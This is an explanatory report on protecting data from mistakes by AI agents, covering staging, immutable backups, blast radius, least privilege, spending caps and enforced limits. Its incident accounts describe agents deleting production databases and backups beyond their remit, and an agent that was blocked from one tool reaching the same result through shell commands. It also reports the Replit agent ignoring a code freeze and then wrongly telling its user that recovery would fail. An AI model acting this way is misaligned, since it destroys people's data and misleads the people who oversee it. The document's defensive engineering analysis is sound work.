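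The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a bad software update raises *μ* from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. Customers would get worse service in the meantime, which staging would have prevented. *μ* also counts only what the monitoring detects. If a command deleted data without setting off an alert or damaging a machine, *μ* would not rise, and the system would keep the change.

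Being able to undo made the agents much more successful. On 13 repair problems, STRATUS with GPT-4o solved 69.2%. It solved 23.1% when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, and 15.4% when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs evidently made the next repair harder. The sample is small and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the size of the gain may differ today. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that all the reports of such agents in real use come from the operators that built them, and that nobody has independently replicated the results.

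An agent that returns to a saved state must also remember why it went back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent can request a rollback but cannot carry it out. A reviewer, which runs on the same model, decides whether to go back, and a selector chooses the saved state. The reviewer also checks the agent's progress at intervals, in case the agent has not noticed a problem. Before restoring the saved state, the system records what it learned from the failed attempt and stores these notes outside the saved states, so that the rollback does not erase them.

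Yu and colleagues tested this on simulated science experiments with the model DeepSeek-V3. The agent succeeded in 67.9% of tasks without any recovery method, 69.4% with rollback but no notes, 70.5% with notes but no rollback, and 76.8% with both. The full system averaged fewer than one rollback per task. An earlier method that averaged about three succeeded in only 53.5% of tasks, so frequent rollback can do more harm than good. A program could restore these simulated worlds exactly, which is rarely possible in a business. *DART* (2026), a study of recovery in agents that use tools, likewise finds that saved states are not enough when later work depends on the step to be undone.

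### What staging misses

Staging protects only against changes that pass through it. In the PocketOS incident, the agent sent its deletion request over the network to Railway. YoloFS would have staged any changes to files on the developer's computer, but the request would still have deleted the volume. Caper would have stopped the request by disconnecting the network, but an agent that manages cloud servers needs a connection to do its job. Wu and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a program that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. This may work for a simple notification, but it is less useful when the agent's next step depends on the real answer, such as whether a payment has gone through.

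The other weakness is the person who commits the changes. Wu and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Users may approve many of these out of habit, although the figure does not mean that they miss 93% of harmful requests, since most requests are presumably harmless. A single review at the end of a session reduces the number of decisions, but each one covers more changes.

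If the agent fails to correct a share *a* of harmful changes and the user accepts a share *u* of those, the share that reaches the real files is *au*. In Zhong and colleagues' test, *a* was 3 in 11, or 27%, so a user who caught half of those changes would reduce the total to about 14%. But *u* is likely to be higher for these changes than for other harmful changes, because the agent accepted them as a normal part of the task and a hurried user may do the same. A reviewer who knows the project, or a fixed rule that flags every deleted source file, would add a more independent check.

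Once the user commits, YoloFS deletes and overwrites the real files, and its staging area no longer protects the old versions. Before the commit, the staged changes are on the same disk as the originals, so a disk failure can destroy both. Recovery in either case requires a copy stored elsewhere.

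## Immutable and independently stored backups

A backup is a separate copy of data from an earlier time. People often confuse backups with replicas and snapshots. A replica is a live duplicate that a company can switch to when the main server fails. It receives every change almost immediately, including mistaken deletions. A snapshot preserves an earlier state, but it often sits on the same disk as the original or disappears when someone deletes the original.

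Two measures describe how useful a backup is. The recovery point is the time the backup restores the data to, and anything written after that is lost. The recovery time is how long the restoration takes. If a company backs up its data every midnight and needs six hours to restore it, a failure at 11 p.m. erases 23 hours of work and causes six hours of downtime.

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had replicas, snapshots and backups, but nearly all of them failed on the same night. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that its engineers were rebuilding the replica of their main database, which required deleting the replica's files first. One engineer ran the deletion on the main server by mistake and stopped it after a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 gigabytes. The team then looked for a copy to restore.

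| Copy | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | Taking over from a failed server | Engineers had just wiped it |
| Daily backup, stored with Amazon | Recovering lost data | The storage was empty |
| Azure disk snapshots | Replacing a failed disk | Nobody had switched them on for the database |
| Automatic daily snapshot | Filling the test system with realistic data | Almost 24 hours old |
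| Manual snapshot | Preparing a test of the database | Six hours old |

GitLab's daily backups were missing because the backup program was an older version than the database and stopped with an error. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving server rejected them because they lacked a security signature. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups, so nobody noticed they were failing.

GitLab recovered with the manual snapshot, which an engineer had taken that afternoon for an unrelated test. Copying the data back took about 18 hours because the test system used cheap, slow disks. GitLab lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts, all created after the snapshot. The projects' code survived because GitLab had stored it separately, and the engineers used it to rebuild the lost projects in a basic form.

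A copy made for another purpose can also be incomplete. GitLab removes webhooks (automatic messages to other companies' programs) from its test data so that tests cannot trigger them. The engineers had to recover the webhooks from the original snapshot in a separate step.

### What makes a copy independent

The 3-2-1 rule, the best-known advice on backups, is to keep three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. It works well against failed disks and fires. But it covers only devices and locations, so a company can follow it while keeping all three copies in one cloud account, where one command can delete them.

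A backup is independent if no single fault, credential or command can destroy both it and the original. Operators can check this by listing everything the two copies share.

| Shared by both copies | What could destroy both |
|---|---|
| Disk | A hardware failure |
| Account | Closing the account |
| Credential | An agent or thief that uses it |
| Provider | A mistake by the provider's staff |
| Software | A bug in the storage or backup program |
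| Administrator | One person's error or malice |
| Encryption key | Deleting the key |

Keeping copies in different locations is not enough if they all depend on the same subscription, as the Australian pension fund UniSuper found when a blank parameter led to the loss of its cloud systems. UniSuper (2024) published a joint statement with Google Cloud on 8 May. According to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*, the statement said that the fund had duplicated its systems in two geographies, but that the deletion of its subscription "caused deletion across both of these geographies".

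Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) later explained how this happened. In early 2023, Google's staff set up one of the fund's private clouds with an internal tool and left a field empty. The tool then gave the cloud a fixed one-year term, and Google's system deleted it when the year ended. Google normally warns customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so no warning went out.

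The backups that survived were in some ways less remote than the duplicates that were lost. Google Cloud says the fund's backups in its ordinary storage service, in the same region as the deleted systems, were unharmed and, along with another company's backup software, were instrumental in the recovery. The joint statement credits backups held with an additional provider. Neither account specifies how much each copy contributed. The copies in Google's storage survived because the deletion did not extend to that service. A larger mistake by Google might have reached them, but copies with another provider would still have been safe.

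### Common causes of loss

Suppose a company has two copies of its data, and each has a probability *p* of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is *p*². If *p* is 1%, that is one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a share *β* of the losses come from a cause that destroys both copies, such as a stolen administrator's password. The chance of losing both is then approximately

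*P*(both) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

The first term is the chance that a shared cause destroys both copies, and the second is the chance that two unrelated causes each destroy one copy in the same year. With *p* at 1% and *β* at 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%. The total is 0.1081%, or about one in 930, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. This is more than ten times the figure for independent copies.

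A third copy hardly helps if the same cause can destroy all three. The table is based on the assumption that a shared cause always destroys every copy.

| Share of losses with a shared cause | Chance of losing both of two copies | Chance of losing all of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

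A company with two copies and a 10% share would therefore gain much more from giving each copy its own credentials than from buying a third copy under the same account.

An owner who has just lost the original faces worse odds than any of these. The chance that the backup is gone too is *P*(both)/*p*, which is 1% for independent copies but 10.8% when a tenth of losses have a shared cause.

The 10% is only an illustration, and the true share varies by company. It probably rises when a company gives an agent a broad credential, because the agent can then send deletion requests to every service that accepts its token, whereas a failing disk destroys only its own data.

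### Agents and the copies they reached

DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, lost its database and its visible backups to one command on 26 February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by alexeyondata, is the owner's account. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them according to a written description. Terraform records everything it has created in a state file. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began building a duplicate.

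He stopped it and asked his agent, Claude Code, to delete the duplicate parts. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. It then decided that Terraform's command for deleting everything listed in that file would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates individually. The owner thought this sounded logical and let the command run.

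The command destroyed the database and the servers. It also deleted the nightly snapshots, because the request to AWS was to delete everything. AWS support staff then found a snapshot that the owner could not see, much as Railway did for PocketOS, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The database held two and a half years of homework and projects, with more than 1.9 million rows in one table. The snapshot dated from 2 a.m., about 21 hours before the deletion, so it would not have contained work students submitted that day.

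The shared cause was avoidable. The agent had advised the owner to keep a new project separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He has since created backups that Terraform does not manage and turned on deletion protection, though he notes that a command can still turn this off. He does not describe moving the course platform's backups to a separate AWS account, so someone with full control of the existing account might still be able to destroy everything.

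On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox, an ordinary consumer service. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that he used its version history.

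Synchronisation alone would have repeated the deletion in the online folder, but the version history keeps the earlier files on Dropbox's servers. Cross writes that this history was outside Claude's reach, but also that nobody has disclosed how Claude was connected to the files. An agent that could use the professor's browser while he was logged in to Dropbox might have been able to delete the history too.

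Cross also gives a possible explanation for the September incident in which a coding agent deleted 48,000 files. The developer had told the agent to work only on a test copy and leave the original alone. A directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, reportedly caused the agent to treat the original files as part of its task. The deletion also removed the project's local Git history. The account is unverified, but the danger is real because a folder that looks like a copy may contain links to the original.

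An AI agent was probably not involved in the loss of a finished season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*, although Tom's Hardware attributed the loss to one. The story came from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet in October 2026. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

The broadcaster, TV4, then denied it. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found that the cause was human error and no AI was involved. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* reports the same denial. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but a named executive and an investigation are better evidence than anonymous sources.

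The backup failed, regardless of who deleted the edit. The raw footage survived, so the producers can re-edit the series, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027. Raw material can serve as a last backup for anything people can make again, if they have time to do so.

### Immutable backups

An independent copy can still be altered or deleted by its own administrator, or by an agent that obtains the administrator's credential. An immutable backup is a copy that nobody, including administrators, can alter or delete before a set date. Some cloud products sold under this name allow exceptions that defeat the purpose.

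Amazon's S3 storage service has a feature called Object Lock. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that each lock applies to one version of a file. If an agent overwrites a locked file, S3 stores the new contents as another version and keeps the old one. If the agent sends an ordinary deletion request, S3 returns a success message and hides the file behind a marker, but keeps the locked version. A program that reads this message may therefore treat the file as gone even though the owner can still recover it. S3 rejects only requests to permanently delete the locked version itself.

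Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can delete a locked version of a file or shorten its lock. The request must also include an explicit instruction to override the lock, but Amazon's web console adds that instruction by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete the version there without adding it. In compliance mode, no user can delete the version or shorten its lock, not even the root user, who has full control of the account. Users with the right permission can still extend the lock.

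The length of the lock needs protection too. A customer can set a default period for a whole storage area, but a file uploaded with its own period uses that instead. If a backup program has permission to set the period, a mistake in its configuration could lock every new backup for only one day. The customer can prevent this with a policy that sets a minimum period.

A newer S3 option lets the customer place a hold on a file and choose a duration, such as one year, that starts counting down only when someone releases the hold. The file can't be deleted during the hold or the year that follows, so if someone releases the hold by mistake, the owner has a year to notice.

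AWS also sells a separate backup service that lets customers lock a whole vault, which is a container for many backups. The vault lock has the same two modes. A compliance lock begins with a grace period of at least 72 hours, during which the customer can still change or remove it. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove the lock while the vault contains backups.

The grace period exists because locking a vault is itself irreversible. If a locked vault contains a backup with its retention period set to "Always", the customer must keep and pay for it forever. An agent that sets up backups could create this cost by entering one wrong value. Locked copies can also conflict with duties to erase personal data, so a company should decide on the retention period before it applies the lock. It makes sense to deny agents permission to apply a compliance lock.

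### What a lock leaves open

Even the strictest lock has limits. The table compares what people with different powers can still do.

| Protection | Who can remove it early | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Object Lock, governance mode | Anyone with the override permission | A stolen or misused administrator's credential |
| Object Lock, compliance mode | Nobody | Closing the AWS account |
| Backup vault, governance mode | Anyone with sufficient permissions | A stolen or misused administrator's credential |
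| Backup vault, compliance mode | Authorised users during the grace period, then nobody | Closing the AWS account |

When a customer closes an account that contains a locked vault, AWS suspends the account for 90 days and then deletes the vault's contents despite the lock. The customer can reopen the account during those 90 days, so the suspension works like soft deletion. But the warning may go to an inbox that nobody reads, and whoever can close the account has more power over the backups than the backup administrator does.

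Deleting a locked backup's encryption key also makes the backup unrecoverable. AWS sells a more isolated type of vault, called a logically air-gapped vault, that always uses the compliance lock. By default, AWS encrypts this vault with a key that AWS owns, so the customer's administrators, and any agent using their credentials, cannot delete the key. Customers can use their own key instead for more control, but this brings back the risk that an administrator or agent will delete it.

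A lock also does not keep a backup secret. AWS warns that someone with the right permissions can still share certain locked disk snapshots with other accounts. For some server backups, an administrator can also turn on a setting that blocks restoration until somebody turns it off. The data remains safe, but a company that does not know about the setting could waste hours during an emergency.

### Requiring a second person

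In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, an attacker with a single backup administrator's credential can stop backups and delete existing ones, according to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*. The attacker can also switch off immutability if the customer has not locked it, and shorten the period for which deleted backups remain recoverable if the customer has not made soft deletion permanent.

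Microsoft's remedy is to require two people for these operations. The backup administrator makes a request, and the owner of a separate resource, called a Resource Guard, approves it. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* explains that the operation fails unless the person performing it also has sufficient permissions on the Resource Guard. The second approval adds no protection if one person or agent holds both the backup permissions and those on the Resource Guard.

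Approval by several people can also restore access to backups when the main account is out of action. AWS lets a customer name a team of trusted people who can together grant a separate recovery account access to an air-gapped vault. Many backup plans lack this safeguard, so a company may have a perfect copy that it can open only with an account that an attacker has taken over or an agent has broken.

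Ransomware provides the most evidence about deliberate attacks on backups. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's data and demand payment for the key. They try to destroy the backups first, because a victim who can restore the data has less reason to pay. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, which sells security products, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year said the attackers had tried to reach their backups, and 57% of the attempts succeeded. Among victims whose backups the attackers reached, 67% paid the ransom, compared with 36% of the others. Veeam, which sells backup software, reported in 2025 that attackers had targeted the backups of 89% of the victims it surveyed.

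Both companies profit from concern about backups, and both surveys rely on victims' reports. The difference in payments doesn't prove that losing the backups caused victims to pay, because organisations with weak backups may have had other weaknesses too. But the companies sell different products, and both found that attackers target backups in the great majority of attacks, which they have an obvious reason to do. A backup that an ordinary administrator can delete is therefore poor protection against an attacker who has the administrator's password.

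The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency, publishes the Essential Eight, a set of basic security measures with three levels of strictness. In the November 2023 version, the first level prevents ordinary users from altering or deleting backups. The second extends this to privileged users, such as system administrators, but exempts backup administrators. The third prevents even backup administrators from doing so during a backup's retention period. Meeting the third level requires something like a compliance lock.

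The rules were written for human accounts but apply easily to agents. An agent that needs to save its work before a risky change should be allowed to create backups but not to alter or delete them. Under the first two levels, a company could undo this protection by letting an agent act as a backup administrator. Under the third, existing backups would survive that mistake, although the agent might still prevent new ones from being made.

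### Testing restoration

GitLab's empty storage shows that a documented backup may not exist. The only reliable way to check is to restore it. After his agent deleted the database, alexeyondata automated this test. AWS makes a backup at 2 a.m., and an hour later a program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program runs a simple query to check that the data is readable. The new database then stays switched off in case the main one fails, and the program deletes the previous day's copy.

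This is a good test of whether the backup opens, and it also shows how long a restoration takes. It is a weaker test of the contents, because the query only counts the rows in one table and would still run without an error if an agent had emptied that table or filled it with nonsense. A better check would compare the row count of every important table with the previous day's, look for recent entries, and examine some records whose correct values are known.

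The frequency of testing matters because backups can stop working silently. Suppose that this happens at random moments, *λ* times a year on average, that a company tests every *T* years, and that each test finds the fault and leads to an immediate repair. On average the fault has existed for half of the interval when the test finds it, so the share of time without a working backup is roughly

*λT*/2.

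With one silent fault a year and a test every 30 days, the company has no working backup about 4% of the time. A weekly test reduces this to about 1%, and a nightly test to 0.14%. A company would therefore have to test every week to achieve the 1% used in the common-cause calculation, even if nothing else could go wrong.

A small trial can also give a misleading estimate of recovery time. Atlassian had practised restoring single sites but not hundreds at once. GitLab's disks copied about 60 megabits per second, and at that speed a five-terabyte database would take almost eight days to copy. A company with that much data should learn its recovery time before it needs the backup, because it can buy faster storage in advance but may be unable to add it during a recovery. GitLab could not move its data from its cheap disks to faster ones.

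Restoration tests are risky when an agent runs them, because the agent needs permission to create and delete databases and could delete the wrong one. When cleaning up after the incident, alexeyondata took care not to confuse the temporary database with the restored one. The safest arrangement is to run the test in a separate account that can read backups but cannot access production.

### Corruption older than the oldest copy

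Backups work best when someone notices the damage quickly. If an agent gradually fills a customer database with wrong addresses, each night's backup preserves the errors, while the older, correct copies expire on schedule. With a retention period of 30 days, a company that discovers the problem on day 31 has no copy from before the errors began. Immutability does not prevent this, because a lock guarantees a copy only until a set date, whether or not the data in it is correct.

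If the time to notice corruption follows the exponential distribution used for soft deletion, with a mean of *τ*, the chance that no clean copy remains after a retention period *R* is again e^(−*R*/*τ*). If corruption takes 30 days to notice on average, keeping backups for 30 days leaves a 37% chance that no clean copy remains. Keeping them for 90 days reduces this to 5%, and keeping them for a year reduces it to almost zero.

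Keeping every daily backup for a year is expensive, but companies can space out the older ones. For example, a company might keep seven daily, four weekly and 12 monthly backups. These 23 backups reach back about as far as 365 daily ones would. The older backups are further apart, though, so if corruption began 100 days ago, the newest clean backup could be up to a month older than that.

Restoring such an old copy in full would also erase more than three months of legitimate work. It is usually better to restore it next to the current database and use it to replace only the damaged records, as GitLab did with its webhooks. A person or program still has to decide what to do with records that both the agent and a customer have changed since the copy was made. The three-way merge described earlier can separate some of these changes, but only if the agent's changes can be identified. This makes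 a log of the agent's actions, stored out of its reach, valuable even though it contains no copy of the data.

As soon as anyone suspects corruption, the company should stop older backups from expiring, because an investigation can take weeks and the most useful copy is often the one closest to expiry. Object Lock's legal hold protects a version until someone with permission removes the hold.

The engineers must then find the newest clean copy. If they can recognise the corruption and it has persisted since it began, they can restore and test the middle copy, then repeat with the newer half if that copy is clean or the older half if it is corrupt. This takes about nine restorations for 365 daily copies and about five for 23 copies. At GitLab's 18 hours per restoration, five would take almost four days.

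## Limits on how much one action can reach

Searching old backups for a clean copy can take days, and the repair work increases with the amount of data an agent has damaged. Engineers can reduce this work in advance by limiting an action's blast radius, the most damage it can do.

### Reach, likelihood and recovery

Blast radius is separate from how often an agent makes mistakes and from whether anyone can repair the damage. Suppose that each action has a probability *p* of being a destructive error, that such an error can destroy at most *B* dollars' worth of data, and that the owner can recover a share *ρ* of it. The expected permanent loss per action is then at most

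*p* × *B* × (1 − *ρ*).

A better model lowers *p*, a good backup raises *ρ*, and a narrower credential lowers *B*. In the PocketOS incident, *ρ* turned out to be close to 1, but the token covered the whole account, so *B* was the value of everything the company kept with Railway.

Some researchers use the term differently. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that proposes repairs to online services and scores each repair *a* with

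*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*).

The sum covers the services connected to the one under repair. The weight *w*(*s*) reflects how much traffic service *s* handles, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the estimated probability that the repair will degrade it. This is an expected loss, so it combines reach with likelihood. A repair with a 1% chance of disabling ten services of weight 1 scores 0.1, and so does a repair that is certain to disable one service of weight 0.1. The score may help in choosing between two repairs, but it doesn't show how much damage either could do in the worst case.

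*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in AI agents, describes a measure closer to pure reach, the number of resources that somebody can access in a permission graph. An engineer can draw such a graph with an arrow from each credential to everything it opens and, though these are easy to forget, arrows from each file to any credentials stored in it. The PocketOS agent was working in a test system, but arrows led from there to a file, from the file to a token, and from the token to the production database. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise derives blast radius from what an agent is able to do, and points out that a warning in its prompt removes none of those abilities.

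### Least privilege and narrow credentials

The principle of least privilege is an old rule for limiting how much one action can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. An agent that writes a weekly sales report needs to read the sales table, but not to change it or read the payroll.

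Many agent products now offer such limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found settings for them in 16 production systems, including limits on tools, files, networks and credentials. Codex, for example, disconnects the network by default, and Amazon recommends read-only database access for Bedrock.

People often grant agents broad privileges once, for convenience, and never review them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments with the agent's privileges. Anyone who can influence an agent can potentially use everything it has access to. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request, because an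 agent checked only at the start may keep using a permission after it is withdrawn. They also advise against letting agents change their own privileges.

They also recommend replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job ends, so that forgotten credentials stop working. Crane had created the stray token for managing web domains, and if it had expired after that job, it would have been useless to the agent that found it. Expiry does little against a fast mistake, though. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a token that lasted five minutes would have allowed it.

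Separate accounts for testing and production give a stronger boundary. A cloud provider will reject a request from the test account to delete something in the production account, unless someone has granted cross-account access. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the test system, and it would have been right if the accounts had been separate and the test side had held no production credential.

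### Cells and gradual rollout

A company can also divide its production system into cells. Each cell is a complete copy of the service, with its own servers, database and credentials, and serves a fixed group of customers. An agent with credentials for only one of ten equal cells can harm at most a tenth of the customers.

Cells can make a total loss much less likely even when they don't reduce the average loss. Suppose a maintenance job has a 1% chance of destroying the database it runs on, and all customers share one database. If the company splits that database into ten cells, somebody has to run the job ten times, and each customer still faces a 1% risk. But if the errors are independent, the chance of losing everybody's data falls from 1% to practically zero, and a company is much more likely to survive losing a tenth of its data than all of it. However, the company now has to run ten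 databases and a shared component that directs customers to the right cell, and a fault in that component can still affect everyone.

Errors are not independent if an agent applies the same faulty change to every cell. Engineers therefore introduce changes gradually, starting with a small share of the system and continuing only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a change goes to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, and that engineers have an 80% chance of noticing a fault at each of the first two stages. The expected share of customers affected by a faulty change is

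0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.2 × 100% = 6.4%.

This calculation depends on the fault being visible in the early stages. If it stays hidden until the end, the share is 100%.

A single policy change caused a worldwide Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added code two weeks earlier to Service Control, the program that checks whether each customer's request is authorised and within its limits. They released the code one region at a time, but no policy yet existed that would make it run. On 12 June somebody added such a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere when it read the blank fields.

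Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code within about 40 minutes. Recovery in one of the largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting programs overloaded the database they relied on. Google had rolled out the code gradually, but not the data that activated it. It promised afterwards to roll out such data in stages too.

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a similar rollout. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how it happened. Knight installed new code for its order router, the program that sends orders to the stock exchanges, on a few servers at a time over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

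The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once activated this function. No orders used the switch until a new trading programme opened on 1 August, so the staged installation did not reveal the problem. Then seven servers handled the orders correctly and the eighth started the old function.

That function split a large order into many small ones, and a counter was supposed to stop it once the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too.

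Neither incident involved an AI agent, but an agent that deploys software could repeat both mistakes. Knight's servers also didn't limit losses the way cells should, because each could trade with all of the firm's money. The fault on one server was therefore enough to cause an enormous loss.

### Rate limits and spending caps

Where an agent has to be able to spend money or delete records, a company can still limit how much it does. Let *L* be the largest loss that one action can cause, *n* the number of actions the agent can take per hour, and *t* the hours until someone stops it. If there is also a cap *C* on the total, then

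worst loss = the smaller of *L* × *n* × *t* and *C*.

Suppose an agent can issue 60 refunds an hour, each for up to $100, and starts approving every request. If somebody notices after five hours, the company could have lost up to $30,000. A daily cap of $5,000 would stop the agent after 50 refunds of $100, less than an hour after it started. The table compares this cap with other limits.

| Limits on the agent | Worst loss if noticed after 5 hours, on the same day | Worst loss if noticed after 3 days |
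|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund, 60 refunds an hour | $30,000 | $432,000 |
| $100 per refund, 10 refunds an hour | $5,000 | $72,000 |
| $100 per refund, 60 an hour, $5,000 a day | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| $100 per refund, 60 an hour, $5,000 until a person renews it | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The daily cap allows $20,000 in three days because it resets at each midnight, and a 72-hour period can include parts of four calendar days. Only a cap that a person has to renew limits the loss when nobody is watching. Even then, the company may never recover the $5,000, but by setting the cap it has accepted that loss in advance.

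*L* has to be the largest refund the system permits, not the usual one. If the agent normally refunds $100 but could refund $50,000, the first mistake might cost $50,000. A rate limit doesn't help when a single action can destroy everything, as in the PocketOS deletion. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, recommends separate caps on each call, on the session and on the number of turns, because no one of these caps implies the others. The same method can limit how much data leaves an AI laboratory in a day.

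*Bounded Agents* (2026) extends the idea of a cap to resources that have no price. The people who run the infrastructure give each resource *r* a rating, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. An agent *p* can then reach only

*R*(*S*(*p*)) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ *β*_max(*p*) − *β*_consumed(*p*)}.

An agent can access a resource only if its permissions *S*(*p*) allow it and the resource's rating fits within what remains of the agent's budget. For example, if the budget is 0.5 and the agent has used 0.3, it can still access a resource rated 0.1 but not one rated 0.4, even if its credential is valid for both.

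The system checks the budget and deducts from it in a single indivisible step before each action runs. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could each pass the check and together exceed the budget. The paper also proves that when an agent delegates work to another, the second agent can never reach more than the first. The proof covers only a single chain of delegation, so if an agent starts ten helpers at once, they need to share one budget. The ratings are human judgments, so the guarantee gives little protection if someone has rated the production database at only 0.1.

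A cap must stop the action automatically. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the mistaken trades ended up, but no program blocked new orders when the account went over it. Staff watched the positions on a screen that did not show the limits, gave no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but staff did not usually read such messages.

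Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. It built up these positions in 45 minutes, adding almost $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit of $2 million could have stopped the orders in about a second. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost roughly $140,000. The actual loss would have been somewhat higher, because orders already on their way to the exchanges could still have gone through. The SEC criticised Knight's limits for ignoring such orders.

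Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. In 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk mistakenly traded on test data, and it then fixed only that system. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

### Interfaces without a destructive command

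Designers can also leave the most dangerous command out of the tool. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how Prisma did this with its database management software. Earlier versions had a reset command that erased the whole database, and they sometimes suggested it when they met a problem they could not handle. Database tools also tend to print warnings that name the option for overriding them. An agent trying to finish a task may follow that advice. In one case Madden cites, an agent asked to change one field ended up deleting 87 tables from a production database.

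The new version, Prisma 8, has no reset command. If an update would destroy data, the program lists the tables and columns affected, and the user's consent covers only those. Each migration (a planned change to the database's structure) records which version of the structure it starts from and will not run on a database with a different version.

These are real improvements, but Madden is describing his own company's product, and some gaps remain. An agent can still remove a table from the written description of the database and then accept the deletion, although a reviewer could see the change. If the test and production databases have the same version of the structure, a migration meant for one will run on the other. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database password from connecting directly and running any command. Leaving destructive commands out of an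 interface therefore limits the damage only if the agent has no other way to reach the database. Prisma plans a service that runs migrations for the agent, so that the agent never needs the password.

### Instructions, filters and enforced limits

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing an agent from Replit, which sells AI tools for building software. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to the production system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still change the database. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development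 databases from production ones, a limit that holds even if the agent ignores its instructions.

*Agentic Security* argues that an instruction changes what a model is likely to request but does not block any request. An agent whose limits exist only in its prompt will therefore cross them at least as often as somebody succeeds in misleading it, for example by hiding commands in a web page it reads. Instructions are still worth giving because they make errors less likely. OpenAI's written confirmation policy made unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol much rarer. But instructions do not reduce the damage that an error can do when it happens.

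Zhong and colleagues found that in 56 of their 290 reports, agents had failed to follow the user's instructions. In 38 of these, the agent ignored an instruction, and in 28, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context when the harness shortened a long conversation. Some reports involved both. A more obedient model would not solve the second problem, because the instruction would still be missing from its context.

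Many harnesses add a filter that compares the text of each command with a list of forbidden patterns. These lists can be long. Codex has 120 rules in about 4,700 lines of code, and the Copilot agent in the editor VS Code has 122 rules in 5,600. But one effect can have many wordings, and a short, familiar command can start a script that does almost anything. Zhong and colleagues counted 52 reports in which a filter failed because it judged the wording of a command and not its effect. In another 77, the harness restricted one of its own tools, but the agent got the same result with an ordinary shell command. (Some reports may fall into both groups.)

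A limit on effects applies no matter which command or program the agent uses. For example, if the operating system blocks the agent's account from deleting anything in a folder, the designer does not need to predict every command that might delete files there.

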